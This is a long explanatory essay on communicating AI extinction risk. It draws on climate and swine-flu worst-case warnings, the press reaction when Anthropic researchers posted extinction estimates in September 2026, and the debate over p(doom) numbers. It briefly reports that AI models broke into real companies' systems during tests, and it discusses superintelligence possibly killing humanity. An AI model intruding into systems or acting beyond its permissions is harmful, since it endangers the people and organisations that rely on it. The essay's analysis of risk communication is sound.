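Yoshua Bengio, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent in 2023, wrote a recommendation that appears near the top of *AI 2027*. He highly recommends reading it, adds that "nobody has a crystal ball", and says this kind of writing can help people notice important questions and illustrate what emerging risks could lead to. In two sentences, short enough for most book covers, he endorses the exercise without endorsing its dates or ending.

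Ruth can say a little more on a card beside her stack of books. Customers will assume she shares the authors' confidence unless she says otherwise, and the books may well move them, as Soares's talk moved newcomers at Harvard. For *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, she could write: "This is the clearest case I know for worrying about human extinction from AI. The authors are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill us all. I think the chance is about one in five if companies build it the way they're going, and one in ten overall. I'm not sure about the authors' plan for computer chips."

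If she doesn't want to give numbers, she could prevent the worst misunderstanding by saying "they are much surer than I am." Calling it "a vital and terrifying book" would not prevent it, even though she might sincerely mean it.

For a scenario, the card should also separate the story from the danger it illustrates. Tversky and Kahneman found that 65 percent of people made the conjunction error when asked what percentage of men fitted a description, but only 25 percent did when asked how many out of 100 men fitted it. Ruth could use counts too, and write, "Out of a thousand ways the future might go, I think AI kills everyone in about a hundred. This story is one of them."

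## What happened when climate and pandemic warnings led with the worst case?

Climate scientists and health officials were presenting worst cases to the public long before there were leaflets about AI. Their audiences often mistook an unlikely outcome for the expected one, which is what Ruth's critic fears. It is much harder to show that people trusted the experts less afterwards.

### How an extreme scenario became "business as usual"

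Climate modellers project future warming from assumptions about how much greenhouse gas people will emit. In the 2010s many of them used four standard pathways, of which RCP8.5 had the highest emissions. (RCP stands for Representative Concentration Pathway, and 8.5 is roughly the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere would trap by 2100.) Its developers built it as a high-emissions scenario, but according to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), scientific papers and the popular press widely described it as "business as usual".

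The label "business as usual" had some basis, because RCP8.5 assumed no new policies to cut emissions. But most people take the phrase to mean what will happen if we carry on as we are, so a study of crop failures under RCP8.5 sounded like a forecast.

In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* to calling the RCP8.5 emissions scenario "business as usual". They argued that it would require coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century, while clean energy was getting cheaper, and that existing policies were more likely to lead to about 3°C of warming. The climate scientist Michael Mann was not persuaded, and in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Mann (2020) pointed out that people usually cited a range of 3 to 5°C. He also noted that a *Wall Street Journal* article had already used an earlier version of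 Hausfather's argument to dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions. Neither side thought 3°C of warming would be harmless.

Others defended the scenario itself. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) found that total emissions to date were within 1 percent of the pathway's. It also called RCP8.5 the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies, and a useful tool for measuring physical risk. These are good reasons to keep using it in research, since an engineer can test a sea wall against RCP8.5 without expecting it to happen. They support the label more weakly, because a close match so far is little evidence of how much coal people will burn in the 2080s.

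In *BAU wow wow* (2020), the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt was willing to drop the term "business as usual" but thought the change "just not very substantive". He was probably right for modellers, who know what went into the scenario, but newspaper readers don't, and the label may be their only indication of how likely the scenario is.

### "Climate Endgame"

Two years later, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists were neglecting the worst outcomes. They asked whether climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and called the subject "dangerously underexplored". Text-mining studies had found that reports by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave warming of at least 3°C less coverage than its likelihood warranted.

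Part of their case resembles Ruth's. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 3°C, with an 18 percent chance of more than 4.5°C. Kemp and colleagues thought too much was at stake to ignore outcomes like that. They also expected worst cases to motivate people, as the idea of "nuclear winter" had rallied support for disarmament in the 1980s.

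The 2022 paper *Climate Endgame* defined extinction risk separately from global catastrophic risk, the risk of losing a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption to critical systems such as food. It gave no probability for either. The University of Cambridge's press release, *Climate change* (2022), put climate change's "potential to end humanity" in its headline. In a Climate Matters blog post also titled *Climate Endgame* (2022), a climate researcher recalls that newspaper coverage seemed to suggest we were heading for a global catastrophe and possible extinction, whereas the paper had asked for research into whether this could happen.

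Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied in the same journal that October with *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that scientists should study catastrophes, but thought extreme scenarios already got too much attention. RCP8.5 and its successor, which they described as widely considered implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the impacts volumes of two recent IPCC reports. On a high-end pathway that they found more plausible, the world would warm by 2.1 to 3.5°C by 2100. Projected damage would be roughly 2 to 15 percent of global income that year, but they still expected people in most countries to be much richer than now.

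Kemp and colleagues answered in *Reply to Burgess et al* that a scenario describes only emissions, so counting how often papers mention one is a poor measure of how much anyone has studied catastrophe. This seems right, since people could publish a thousand papers estimating maize yields under RCP8.5 without studying whether a famine would bring down governments. Researchers may have paid too little attention to extreme consequences even if they focused too much on extreme emissions.

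The first paper gave a range of 2.1 to 3.9°C of warming. Pielke later summarised it as claiming that the world was on track for "as much as 3.9 degrees Celsius". Although he is a critic of worst cases, he quoted the top of the range, as many people did in the sea-level experiments.

Burgess and colleagues also thought that overemphasis had done serious harm. They wrote that forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy, which led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions. They also cited an international survey in which 45 percent of young people said that thoughts of climate change negatively affected their daily lives. The survey can't separate fear of the worst case from fear of the likely one. Governments also had other motives for controlling population, but that example is still serious for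 Ruth, because people who think disaster is coming may accept remedies they would otherwise find monstrous.

### When a worst case is worth telling

The best-known popular account of a climate worst case is "The Uninhabitable Earth", which the journalist David Wallace-Wells published in *New York* magazine in 2017. It drew a huge readership. Mann and others criticised or debated it in public, and Climate Feedback, a site where scientists check press coverage, reviewed its accuracy. Wallace-Wells then expanded it into a book, which Kemp and colleagues later listed among the closest attempts to address how climate change could lead to global catastrophe or extinction. This supports their complaint that the subject has been neglected, since the examples they could find were works of popular science.

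In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), Schmidt used the argument over the article to ask why worst cases cause so much trouble. One reason he gave is that it's hard to tell which are plausible. Scientists can rule out a sudden release of methane big enough to seriously affect the global climate, because there isn't that much methane around and the Arctic has been warmer before without one. But we know we don't understand other dangers well enough, such as refugee crises and the collapse of health services.

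Schmidt doubted that scientists keep quiet about dire possibilities, since many have made dramatic predictions. Some had forecast the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice in the 2010s by simply extending a curve. Another scientist commented that these were exceptions, and that anyone who takes a bold position risks ridicule and public attacks. Schmidt also found little evidence that scientists play down the worst cases to keep people hopeful, which would be Schneider's double ethical bind in reverse.

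Schmidt thought we would have to be "incredibly stupid and incredibly unlucky" to reach the worst cases. Dismissing plausible worst cases makes both the stupidity and the bad luck more likely, while dwelling on impossible ones wastes energy. By this standard, Ruth should talk about extinction as long as it is plausible. Schmidt also thought trying to manage the public's reaction was mostly pointless, because nobody knows what effect it will have. A bold warning sometimes widens the range of policies politicians will discuss and sometimes provokes a backlash.

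### 65,000 deaths from swine flu

Britain confirmed its first cases of swine flu on 27 April 2009. By mid-July the disease had killed 29 people there. On 16 July Sir Liam Donaldson, the Chief Medical Officer for England, told reporters that the health service was planning for a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths.

Planners assumed that 30 percent of the population would catch swine flu, according to Management in Practice's *Swine flu death toll in UK "could reach 65,000"* (2009). StrategicRISK's *But British public told not to panic* reported that they also assumed 0.35 percent of those infected would die. Britain had about 62 million people, so these assumptions give about 65,000 deaths (62 million × 0.30 × 0.0035).

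*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the government's response, explains that planning assumptions describe the scale of problem that organisations should be ready for, and aren't necessarily predictions. A hospital has to decide how many beds to free up before anyone knows how bad an outbreak will be, so it needs a figure that is probably too high.

The word "reasonable" was part of the problem. Each number in the calculation was a reasonable worst case on its own, but both together were much less likely than either, just as the details of a scenario like *AI 2027* are less likely together than separately. The government knew this. Another of its planning texts, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives a reasonable worst case of 750,000 deaths for a flu pandemic and says that combining the figures "can be misleading".

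In *Time for concern, not panic*, the BBC's medical correspondent, Walsh (2009), predicted that headline writers given several possible death tolls for swine flu would choose the biggest. *The Times* went further and reported that "at least" 63,000 people would die, before changing this to "up to". Avian Flu Diary (2009) recorded the correction as it happened. The *Independent* handled its figure better, because the headline of Laurance (2009), *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*, showed that the number was for planning, and the line below it called this a worst case. But even a medical journal's blog, in BMJ's *Swine flu forecast* (2009), treated the worst case as a prediction, referring to the government's "worst case scenario predictions".

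Donaldson had taken great care to say that the figure of 65,000 deaths wasn't a prediction, and Hine found that a number of journalists reported it responsibly. People still got the impression that the government was predicting that many deaths. Hine thought this was partly because officials hadn't published any other figures for how the pandemic might develop. People were also hearing this figure while most of the cases around them were mild.

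In early September officials cut the projection to between 3,000 and 19,000 deaths, according to CIDRAP's *H1N1 FLU BREAKING NEWS* (2009). By 18 March 2010 the known toll was 457, less than 1 percent of the July figure. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* cautions that the pandemic wasn't as mild as many people now believe. The people it killed were relatively young, so more years of life were lost than the death count suggests. That loss was somewhere between those of an ordinary flu year and the 1968 pandemic.

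Hine judged the overall response proportionate and effective. She didn't criticise ministers for ordering enough vaccine for everybody, which she compared to buying insurance against a much worse virus. Her complaint was about using a planner's figure to inform the public. She recommended that officials:

- set up a working group to review how they calculate planning scenarios and use them in public
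- reconsider the term "reasonable worst case", because people easily misunderstand it
- publish scientific forecasts regularly, including best estimates of spread and deaths

So she wanted officials to publish the likely case alongside the worst case, and by the autumn they could have. The first wave had supplied enough data for modellers to forecast the second very accurately, but the government never used those forecasts publicly because it was still concentrating on the planning assumptions.

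### Forecasts with a date on them

Donaldson's figure was an upper limit, but some people have confidently predicted disaster by a particular year. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 such forecasts about the climate, going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe. Forecasts made before 2000 put the apocalypse an average of 22 years away, and later ones an average of 21.

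According to a Carnegie Mellon University press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 percent of their forecasts, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. Forecasts that admitted no uncertainty about the date also tended to appear more often in web searches. Rode and Fischbeck, who did the study, suggest that the media may be biased against uncertainty rather than against science. If so, the public hears most from the people who are surest, whether or not they know most. But the study can't show that leaving out uncertainty made a forecast popular, because famous people, such as the then Prince Charles, who made more than one of the forecasts, attract attention however they word things.

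The 48 failures out of 48 are real evidence of overconfidence, because many climate disasters would leave witnesses if they happened. Rode points out that people can only observe a truly apocalyptic forecast when it fails, which is strictly true of human extinction because nobody would be left to notice it. Some of the warnings were conditional, though. Prince Charles said that ecosystems would collapse irretrievably unless people acted by a certain date. The passing of that date doesn't settle whether he was wrong, because nobody can yet tell whether the collapse has become unavoidable.

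### Did the warnings cost anyone credibility?

Rode and Fischbeck argue that repeated failed forecasts, like the boy who cried wolf, can undermine trust in the underlying science. This is plausible, but they counted forecasts and search results and didn't measure trust. Hine wrote only that the gap between the warning of 65,000 deaths and what people could see "could have risked" the government's credibility. Surveys at the time found the public very satisfied with the amount of information available, and hardly any doctors or politicians dissented publicly.

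Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that in early 2020 all four UK governments knew the reasonable worst case for Covid-19, in which up to 80 percent of the population would be infected. Lady Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nevertheless summed up their response as "too little, too late". She put this down partly to misleading assurances that the country was well prepared, so the earlier false alarm over swine flu may not be to blame. In July 2009 a critic in the *London Review of Books* had feared the opposite problem, that planning for the worst had given opinion-formers "undue pessimism". The inquiry has since told governments to stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and to assess a wider range of scenarios.

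In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) studied forecasters who call an event unlikely and then see it happen. Their credibility suffered least when they had stated the probability as a number. Ruth is more likely to face the opposite problem, where a disaster she stressed never happens. But the result suggests that people forgive a surprise more easily when the forecaster gave its probability as a number.

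This evidence therefore doesn't establish that Ruth's leaflet will wreck the credibility of AI safety, or that it carries no risk of doing so.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The climate and flu cases suggest that many people will miss Ruth's caveats. Donaldson gave his in person to specialist health reporters, and many people still took his figure for a prediction. Ruth's audience will get her caveats from a leaflet, or second-hand from someone who has read it.

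The climate and pandemic warnings are a poorer guide to how much trust her 10 percent deserves. Climate scientists estimate extreme warming with models that they can check against measurements and past climates. Flu planners had three twentieth-century pandemics to work from, including the one of 1918, which killed about 2 percent of the people who caught it. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so estimates of extinction from AI rest mostly on people's judgement. The difference is smaller for the most extreme climate claims. Scientists can use physics to estimate the probability of 4.5°C of warming, but estimating whether that would end humanity also takes a great deal of judgement.

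Estimates of AI extinction risk are also harder to check against data. In 2009, seven weeks of data were enough to cut the top figure from 65,000 to 19,000. Researchers will keep learning about AI from tests of how systems behave, but they have no count of cases from which to calculate a death rate. Humanity would have a 90 percent chance of surviving the next ten years if the risk of extinction in that time were 10 percent, and a 99 percent chance if it were 1 percent, so surviving them would hardly help anyone decide between the two estimates.

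## What happened when an Anthropic researcher put extinction above 10 percent in September 2026?

Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, holds a view much like Ruth's. In September 2026 he published it with a numerical estimate, and the reaction gives some idea of what might happen if Ruth printed her estimate under her headline. The comparison is imperfect because he was replying to a far more famous post that gave no number.

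### Three posts in one night

Late on Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that his colleagues in the industry "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", and that it could do so before the decade ends.

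Hubinger replied that night that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and put his own estimate at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", according to Gaydio, and that he worried about AI using its abilities to build smarter versions of itself. GDN Online noted that he didn't explain how AI would kill everyone.

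Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, then posted in a personal capacity that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones.

The three men made different claims:

| Who | Whose belief he described | Outcome | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | "The people building AI" | It could "kill us all" | By the end of the decade | None |
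| Hubinger | His own, for the number | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% |
| Marks | "AI developers" | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Could be in the next few years | None |

Coxon and Marks reported that colleagues take the possibility of extinction seriously, which a person can do whether they put the chance at 1 percent or 60. Hubinger confirmed that they do, but gave a longer deadline than Coxon's. His "more than 10 percent" has no upper limit, but he would presumably have written "above 50 percent" if he believed that, so a reader can reasonably guess that his estimate isn't far above 10.

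### Why it spread

A reporter at Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views of Coxon's post within two days. Hubinger's post had more than 10 million. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had given similar warnings with much less effect. Jan Leike's 2024 post about leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 post about leaving Anthropic drew roughly one million.

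Coxon's post contained no probability, so a number can't directly explain why so many people read it. Lichtenberg suggests that Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity bills. He also mentions what economists call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 150 million views don't show whether Coxon is right.

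Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Daniel Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination rather than a mass political campaign, and thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so widely.

Still, Hubinger's reply probably mattered a lot. Axios judged that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once he backed it. A former employee may have a grudge, but Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and was responsible for the problem he was describing. Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, cited Hubinger's comments when he wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to ask for an international treaty on AI.

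### How the claims ran together

Many readers saw the three posts only through news reports, which changed them in small ways. Axios opened *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* by reporting that all three researchers warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". The article quotes Hubinger correctly further down, but a reader who remembers the opening may take his 10 percent as the chance of extinction by 2030. If the risk were exactly 10 percent and spread evenly over ten years, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4 percent. Hubinger would probably put less of the risk in those early years, since he thinks present models pose little danger.

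Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, attributes the 10 percent figure to Coxon and describes Hubinger as agreeing with it. This gives the impression that two people arrived at the figure, when only one did.

The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, drops "more than", which understates Hubinger's view. The article's first paragraph also says the 10 percent applies "without proper safeguards", a condition Hubinger had not attached. Adding a condition can greatly change what a number means. Ruth's figure, for example, doubles when she assumes somebody builds superintelligence on the current path. Readers of the article might think Hubinger expects proper safeguards to arrive and puts the overall risk much lower.

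The CBS News headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* combines the number with the word "could." Hubinger had used them in separate sentences, first saying that he thinks AI could kill everyone and then saying how likely he thinks that is. Together, they could mean a more than 10 percent chance that AI will become *capable* of killing everyone, which is a much milder claim.

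Some changes made the warning milder. According to an article in Fortune (2026), Coxon warned that "some" people working on AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. He had originally written about the people building AI in general, and about all of us dying.

None of these errors is outrageous, and most of the articles quote at least one of the posts accurately. But they all appeared within a week, in coverage of posts only a few sentences long. If Ruth gives a reporter her estimate, she should expect the article to leave out the estimate's date or conditions, and perhaps to credit it to someone else.

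### What people inside the laboratories confirmed

Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Axios journalists had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and found them increasingly "spooked". Lambert, who doesn't work at either company, thinks many employees of the leading labs share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a majority.

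The posts are good evidence that the fear of extinction is real and reaches senior staff, but they are a poor guide to how many people share it. Coxon himself contrasted Anthropic with OpenAI, where he thought many people hadn't fully grasped the stakes. If he was right, many of "the people building AI" don't earnestly believe that it could kill us all, because they haven't thought hard about it. The colleagues who supported him in public were also safety researchers, whose job is to worry about this.

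Coxon told Axios in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared it would have to cut corners under pressure. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thinks the safety work is genuine but inadequate. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts.

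His accusation that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press is harder to check. The day after posting it, he told Axios that some industry leaders have said publicly that they "expect the potential for human extinction". Both remarks can be true if the leaders describe the risk mildly. Dario Amodei, for example, has publicly given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which is much milder wording than "kill all humans".

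After that night, nobody could accuse Hubinger of concealment, because he had named the outcome, given a probability and a time period, and admitted that his employer had no solution. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall writes that no public relations team would have approved Hubinger's reply. Critics then questioned the probability and his reasons for publishing it.

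### "Irresponsible" and "made-up"

Bryan Cantrill, a computer engineer, compared the posts to a prank he had pulled as a student. He and some friends ran into a computer lab full of people writing term papers and shouted that a virus was spreading through the machines. People yanked out cables and lost their work. When the students said it was a joke, some people refused to believe them.

Cantrill says he has never seen technologists spread fear as irresponsibly as they now do about extinction. To a parent, he says, the figure means a greater than one in ten chance that AI kills their newborn before she reaches middle school. He thinks people who make such claims owe the public evidence to match, and that Coxon offered only vague talk of hacked infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons". He also doubts the claim itself, because engineering takes physical work as well as intelligence,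 and robots seem unlikely to manage that work within the time these fears assume.

The comparison to the prank is unfair in one respect, because Cantrill knew there was no virus, while Hubinger was reporting what he believes. It fits the aftermath better, since frightened people tend not to hear reassurances like Hubinger's remark that present models pose little risk. Cantrill is also right that a warning this grave should come with an explanation of how extinction might happen, which Hubinger didn't give.

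In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) objects specifically to the number. Most people who hear "10%" from an alignment science lead assume it is an expert estimate. But nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Epidemiologists arguing about Covid could at least compare it with earlier outbreaks. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants people to raise them publicly and explain how things could go wrong, without giving a number.

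Coxon had already posted a warning without a probability, and Cantrill still accused him of spreading fear. Readers who aren't given a number also have to supply their own, and the people in the sea-level experiments thought "possible" meant a chance of about 50 percent. So it is far from clear that the public would have been calmer if Hubinger had stopped after "could kill all humans".

Gold's point about how the figure sounded is stronger. The Next Web felt it necessary to tell readers that Hubinger had given a personal estimate, not a company forecast or a measurement. He had written "I personally think", but the headlines omitted those words and included "Anthropic researcher".

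### A one in ten chance on an aircraft

According to Axios, insiders use 10 percent as shorthand for uncertainty, but to everyone else it sounds like a failed safety check, which helps to explain the reaction. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the *next* generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

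Axios' comparison is about Boeing's next generation of planes, which makes it fairer to Hubinger, who thinks the models people use now are fairly safe. The passengers in the example could stay on their current plane, but they would still want to know why Boeing was building the new one.

Hubinger's post was a real warning, since he went straight on from the figure to say that Anthropic had no plan, and outsiders weren't wrong to be alarmed by it. If engineers don't know whether a plane will crash, that uncertainty is itself a reason to keep it on the ground. But the figure isn't a measured failure rate, and Hubinger wasn't talking about today's chatbots.

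### A confession

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport doesn't believe that systems built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. The posts still angered him because he read them as an admission that Anthropic's staff are building what they regard as a weapon of mass destruction. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of product, AI agents that run unsupervised for days with powerful hacking tools, and that companies could stop working on those while losing almost no revenue.

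This criticism holds whether or not Hubinger's number is right. A man who fires a gun that he believes has a bullet in one of its ten chambers is reckless even if the gun turns out to be empty. Stating a probability therefore invites people to ask why anyone who believes it keeps developing AI, a question they can avoid when the warning is vaguer.

Marks had answered that question in his post, writing that companies continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible rivals would otherwise get there first. He works on safety because he hopes to make extinction less likely. Coxon apparently started from much the same fear and concluded that he had to leave. Which of them was right depends on what each man's staying or leaving would change, so it can't be judged from a 10 percent probability alone.

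Newport also read more into the posts than they contain. He describes the staff as saying they "likely can't prevent" a catastrophe, though Hubinger's figure is compatible with an almost 90 percent chance that humanity survives the decade. He says they declared no interest in stopping, but Marks had written that many of them "desperately want to slow down". So at least one attentive and well-informed critic thought the staff expected disaster, even though he had seen Hubinger's figure.

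### Or a sales pitch

Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible gaffe or "fear marketing", coming weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Serazio (2026) thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, because an AI that could wipe out civilisation sounds able to handle work emails.

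Alexander gives three arguments against treating such warnings as a corporate plot:

- Experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried as those inside them.
- Company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology at all.
- As a plot, it would be incredibly stupid.

These are strong arguments about motive, and Coxon's case mostly fits them. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still has a financial stake in the industry through his equity in OpenAI. Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan is also unlikely to be something a marketing department would write.

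But Serazio says the warning helps sell AI "intentional or not", and the first two arguments don't address that claim. Whether it helps depends on how customers and investors react. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, thought some of the posts could be publicity, but said she would plead with investors not to put money into such a company.

### Clear, but about the wrong thing

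Lambert gives Hubinger credit for writing "kill all humans", because people in AI safety often use "existential risk" to mean very different things. The explicit wording let Lambert disagree with the specific claim. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he does want to discuss biological risks and AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure.

Lambert fears the episode will make this harder. People who want AI to advance as fast as possible can now dismiss all safety work as the delusion of "doomers", which leaves little room for someone who worries about AI but not about extinction. This differs from the crowding out that Hoes and Gilardi tested, because Lambert expects people who reject the extinction claim to reject the lesser warnings too.

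The security experts Hall interviewed also wanted to discuss a more immediate problem. That summer, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits said these had generally been security incidents, and that better security practice may be a more attainable place to start. He wouldn't predict the future, and he admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. None of this contradicts Hubinger, since a person can work on improving security now and still fear what comes in the next ten years.

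### Did it change what the public thinks?

A poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 found that 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Many of the 27 percent were presumably more pessimistic than Hubinger, so his estimate should have slightly reassured those of them who believed him.

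A poll by Data for Progress came out on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and 25 percent opposed it. The poll came out so soon after the posts that they are very unlikely to have affected its results.

To measure the effect, a pollster would need to repeat the early June question in the same words and ask people which of the posts they had heard about. Even then, a change in the 6 percent might be more informative, because many voters already thought extinction likely, and Hubinger and Coxon wanted them to treat it as urgent.

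## Should advocates state their own probabilities, and in what form?

The main reason for Ruth to print her probability on the leaflet is that readers will otherwise guess it. Omar's guess ran from about 7 to 60 percent, depending on what he assumed about her policy. If she prints "one in ten", he only has to assume she is telling the truth. She may still be tempted to leave the number off, because after Evan Hubinger gave his, Axios found many people treating it as a gaffe or as marketing.

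Stating a probability also helps people judge the speaker. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". A newspaper that left out these views on likelihood could truthfully describe both men as AI scientists discussing the end of humanity. Knowing a speaker's estimate also lets people ask whether his remedy fits his belief. Someone who wants to halt all AI research needs a stronger justification if he puts the chance of doom at 0.1 percent than if he puts it at 50 percent.

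Numbers also make it possible to check forecasters later. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) explains that the psychologist Philip Tetlock found many expert forecasters too vague to hold to account. Tetlock's remedy was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that this isn't wholly satisfactory when the forecast is human extinction. But people who estimate the chance of extinction usually make other predictions about AI, which can be checked sooner. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of such predictions, which would have been impossible if forecasters had said only that AI was moving fast. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated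 it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

### A number for what?

Isaac King wanted people to stop talking about p(doom) partly because it can mean so many things. Two surveys from 2026 show how much the definition matters. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median probability of 0.3 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

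The two panels may not disagree much. The first counted anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The second counted only events that killed more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people.

Advocates can make their probabilities clearer by naming the event. "AI kills everyone" is only slightly longer than "doom" and much harder to misread. But careful wording can still change when somebody repeats it. In Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), an interviewer asks Dario Amodei for his p(doom). He says he really hates the term, then gives a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) restated this as a 25 percent chance of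 human extinction within the next few decades, though his phrase mentions neither extinction nor a time frame. Since professional forecasters made this mistake, Ruth should expect local newspapers to make it too, although her wording would leave them less to fill in.

### Star signs

Eliezer Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than Ruth, but he doesn't want people trading p(doom) numbers either. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he says the number works socially as "some sort of weird astrological sign". He says he spent two decades telling people at parties to stop trading made-up dates for when advanced AI would arrive, and now they trade p(doom) instead. A commenter adds that people with a high number often say to ignore anyone with a low one, and vice versa.

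Yudkowsky also objected that the chance of doom depends on what people do about it, so he wants estimates that assume a particular course of action. He added that two people with the same number may have very different ideas of how AI works, and that most people have never practised giving probabilities and checking how often they were right. He would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

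His question would certainly have separated Hinton from Musk, who give similar numbers and draw opposite conclusions. But it is harder to answer. Commenters asked whose policy he meant and how much risk it could leave. One compared it to asking somebody in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France in the next fifty years. The answer also wouldn't show how likely the speaker thinks extinction is, since a person could want the same treaty at 5 percent or 90. Ruth's leaflet already has her policy on the back, as a petition, but it doesn't give her probability.

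The worry about tribes seems strongest where people know each other's numbers and care about them. Few people who stop at Ruth's stall will have a p(doom) to compare with hers. Leaving hers out also wouldn't stop people from sorting her into a tribe, because anyone who dislikes "doomers" can identify her as one from the headline.

Neel Nanda once refused to give an interviewer his probability because he wasn't particularly confident in it and thought that asking for off-the-cuff figures "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". By September 2026, The Jerusalem Post was reporting his estimate as at least 10 percent. Giving a minimum is sensible for someone in his position because it commits him only to what he is fairly sure of, but a listener could still think he means 80 percent.

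### Can anybody know this?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe three ways in which a forecaster might persuade a sceptic to accept a probability:

- She can count similar cases, as an insurer does with drivers. Nobody has any past cases of superintelligence.
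- She can calculate it from a theory. Scientists do this for asteroids, by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but they have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.
- She can use her judgement and point to her record on other questions. But a good record at predicting elections doesn't show that she can predict something so unlike an election.

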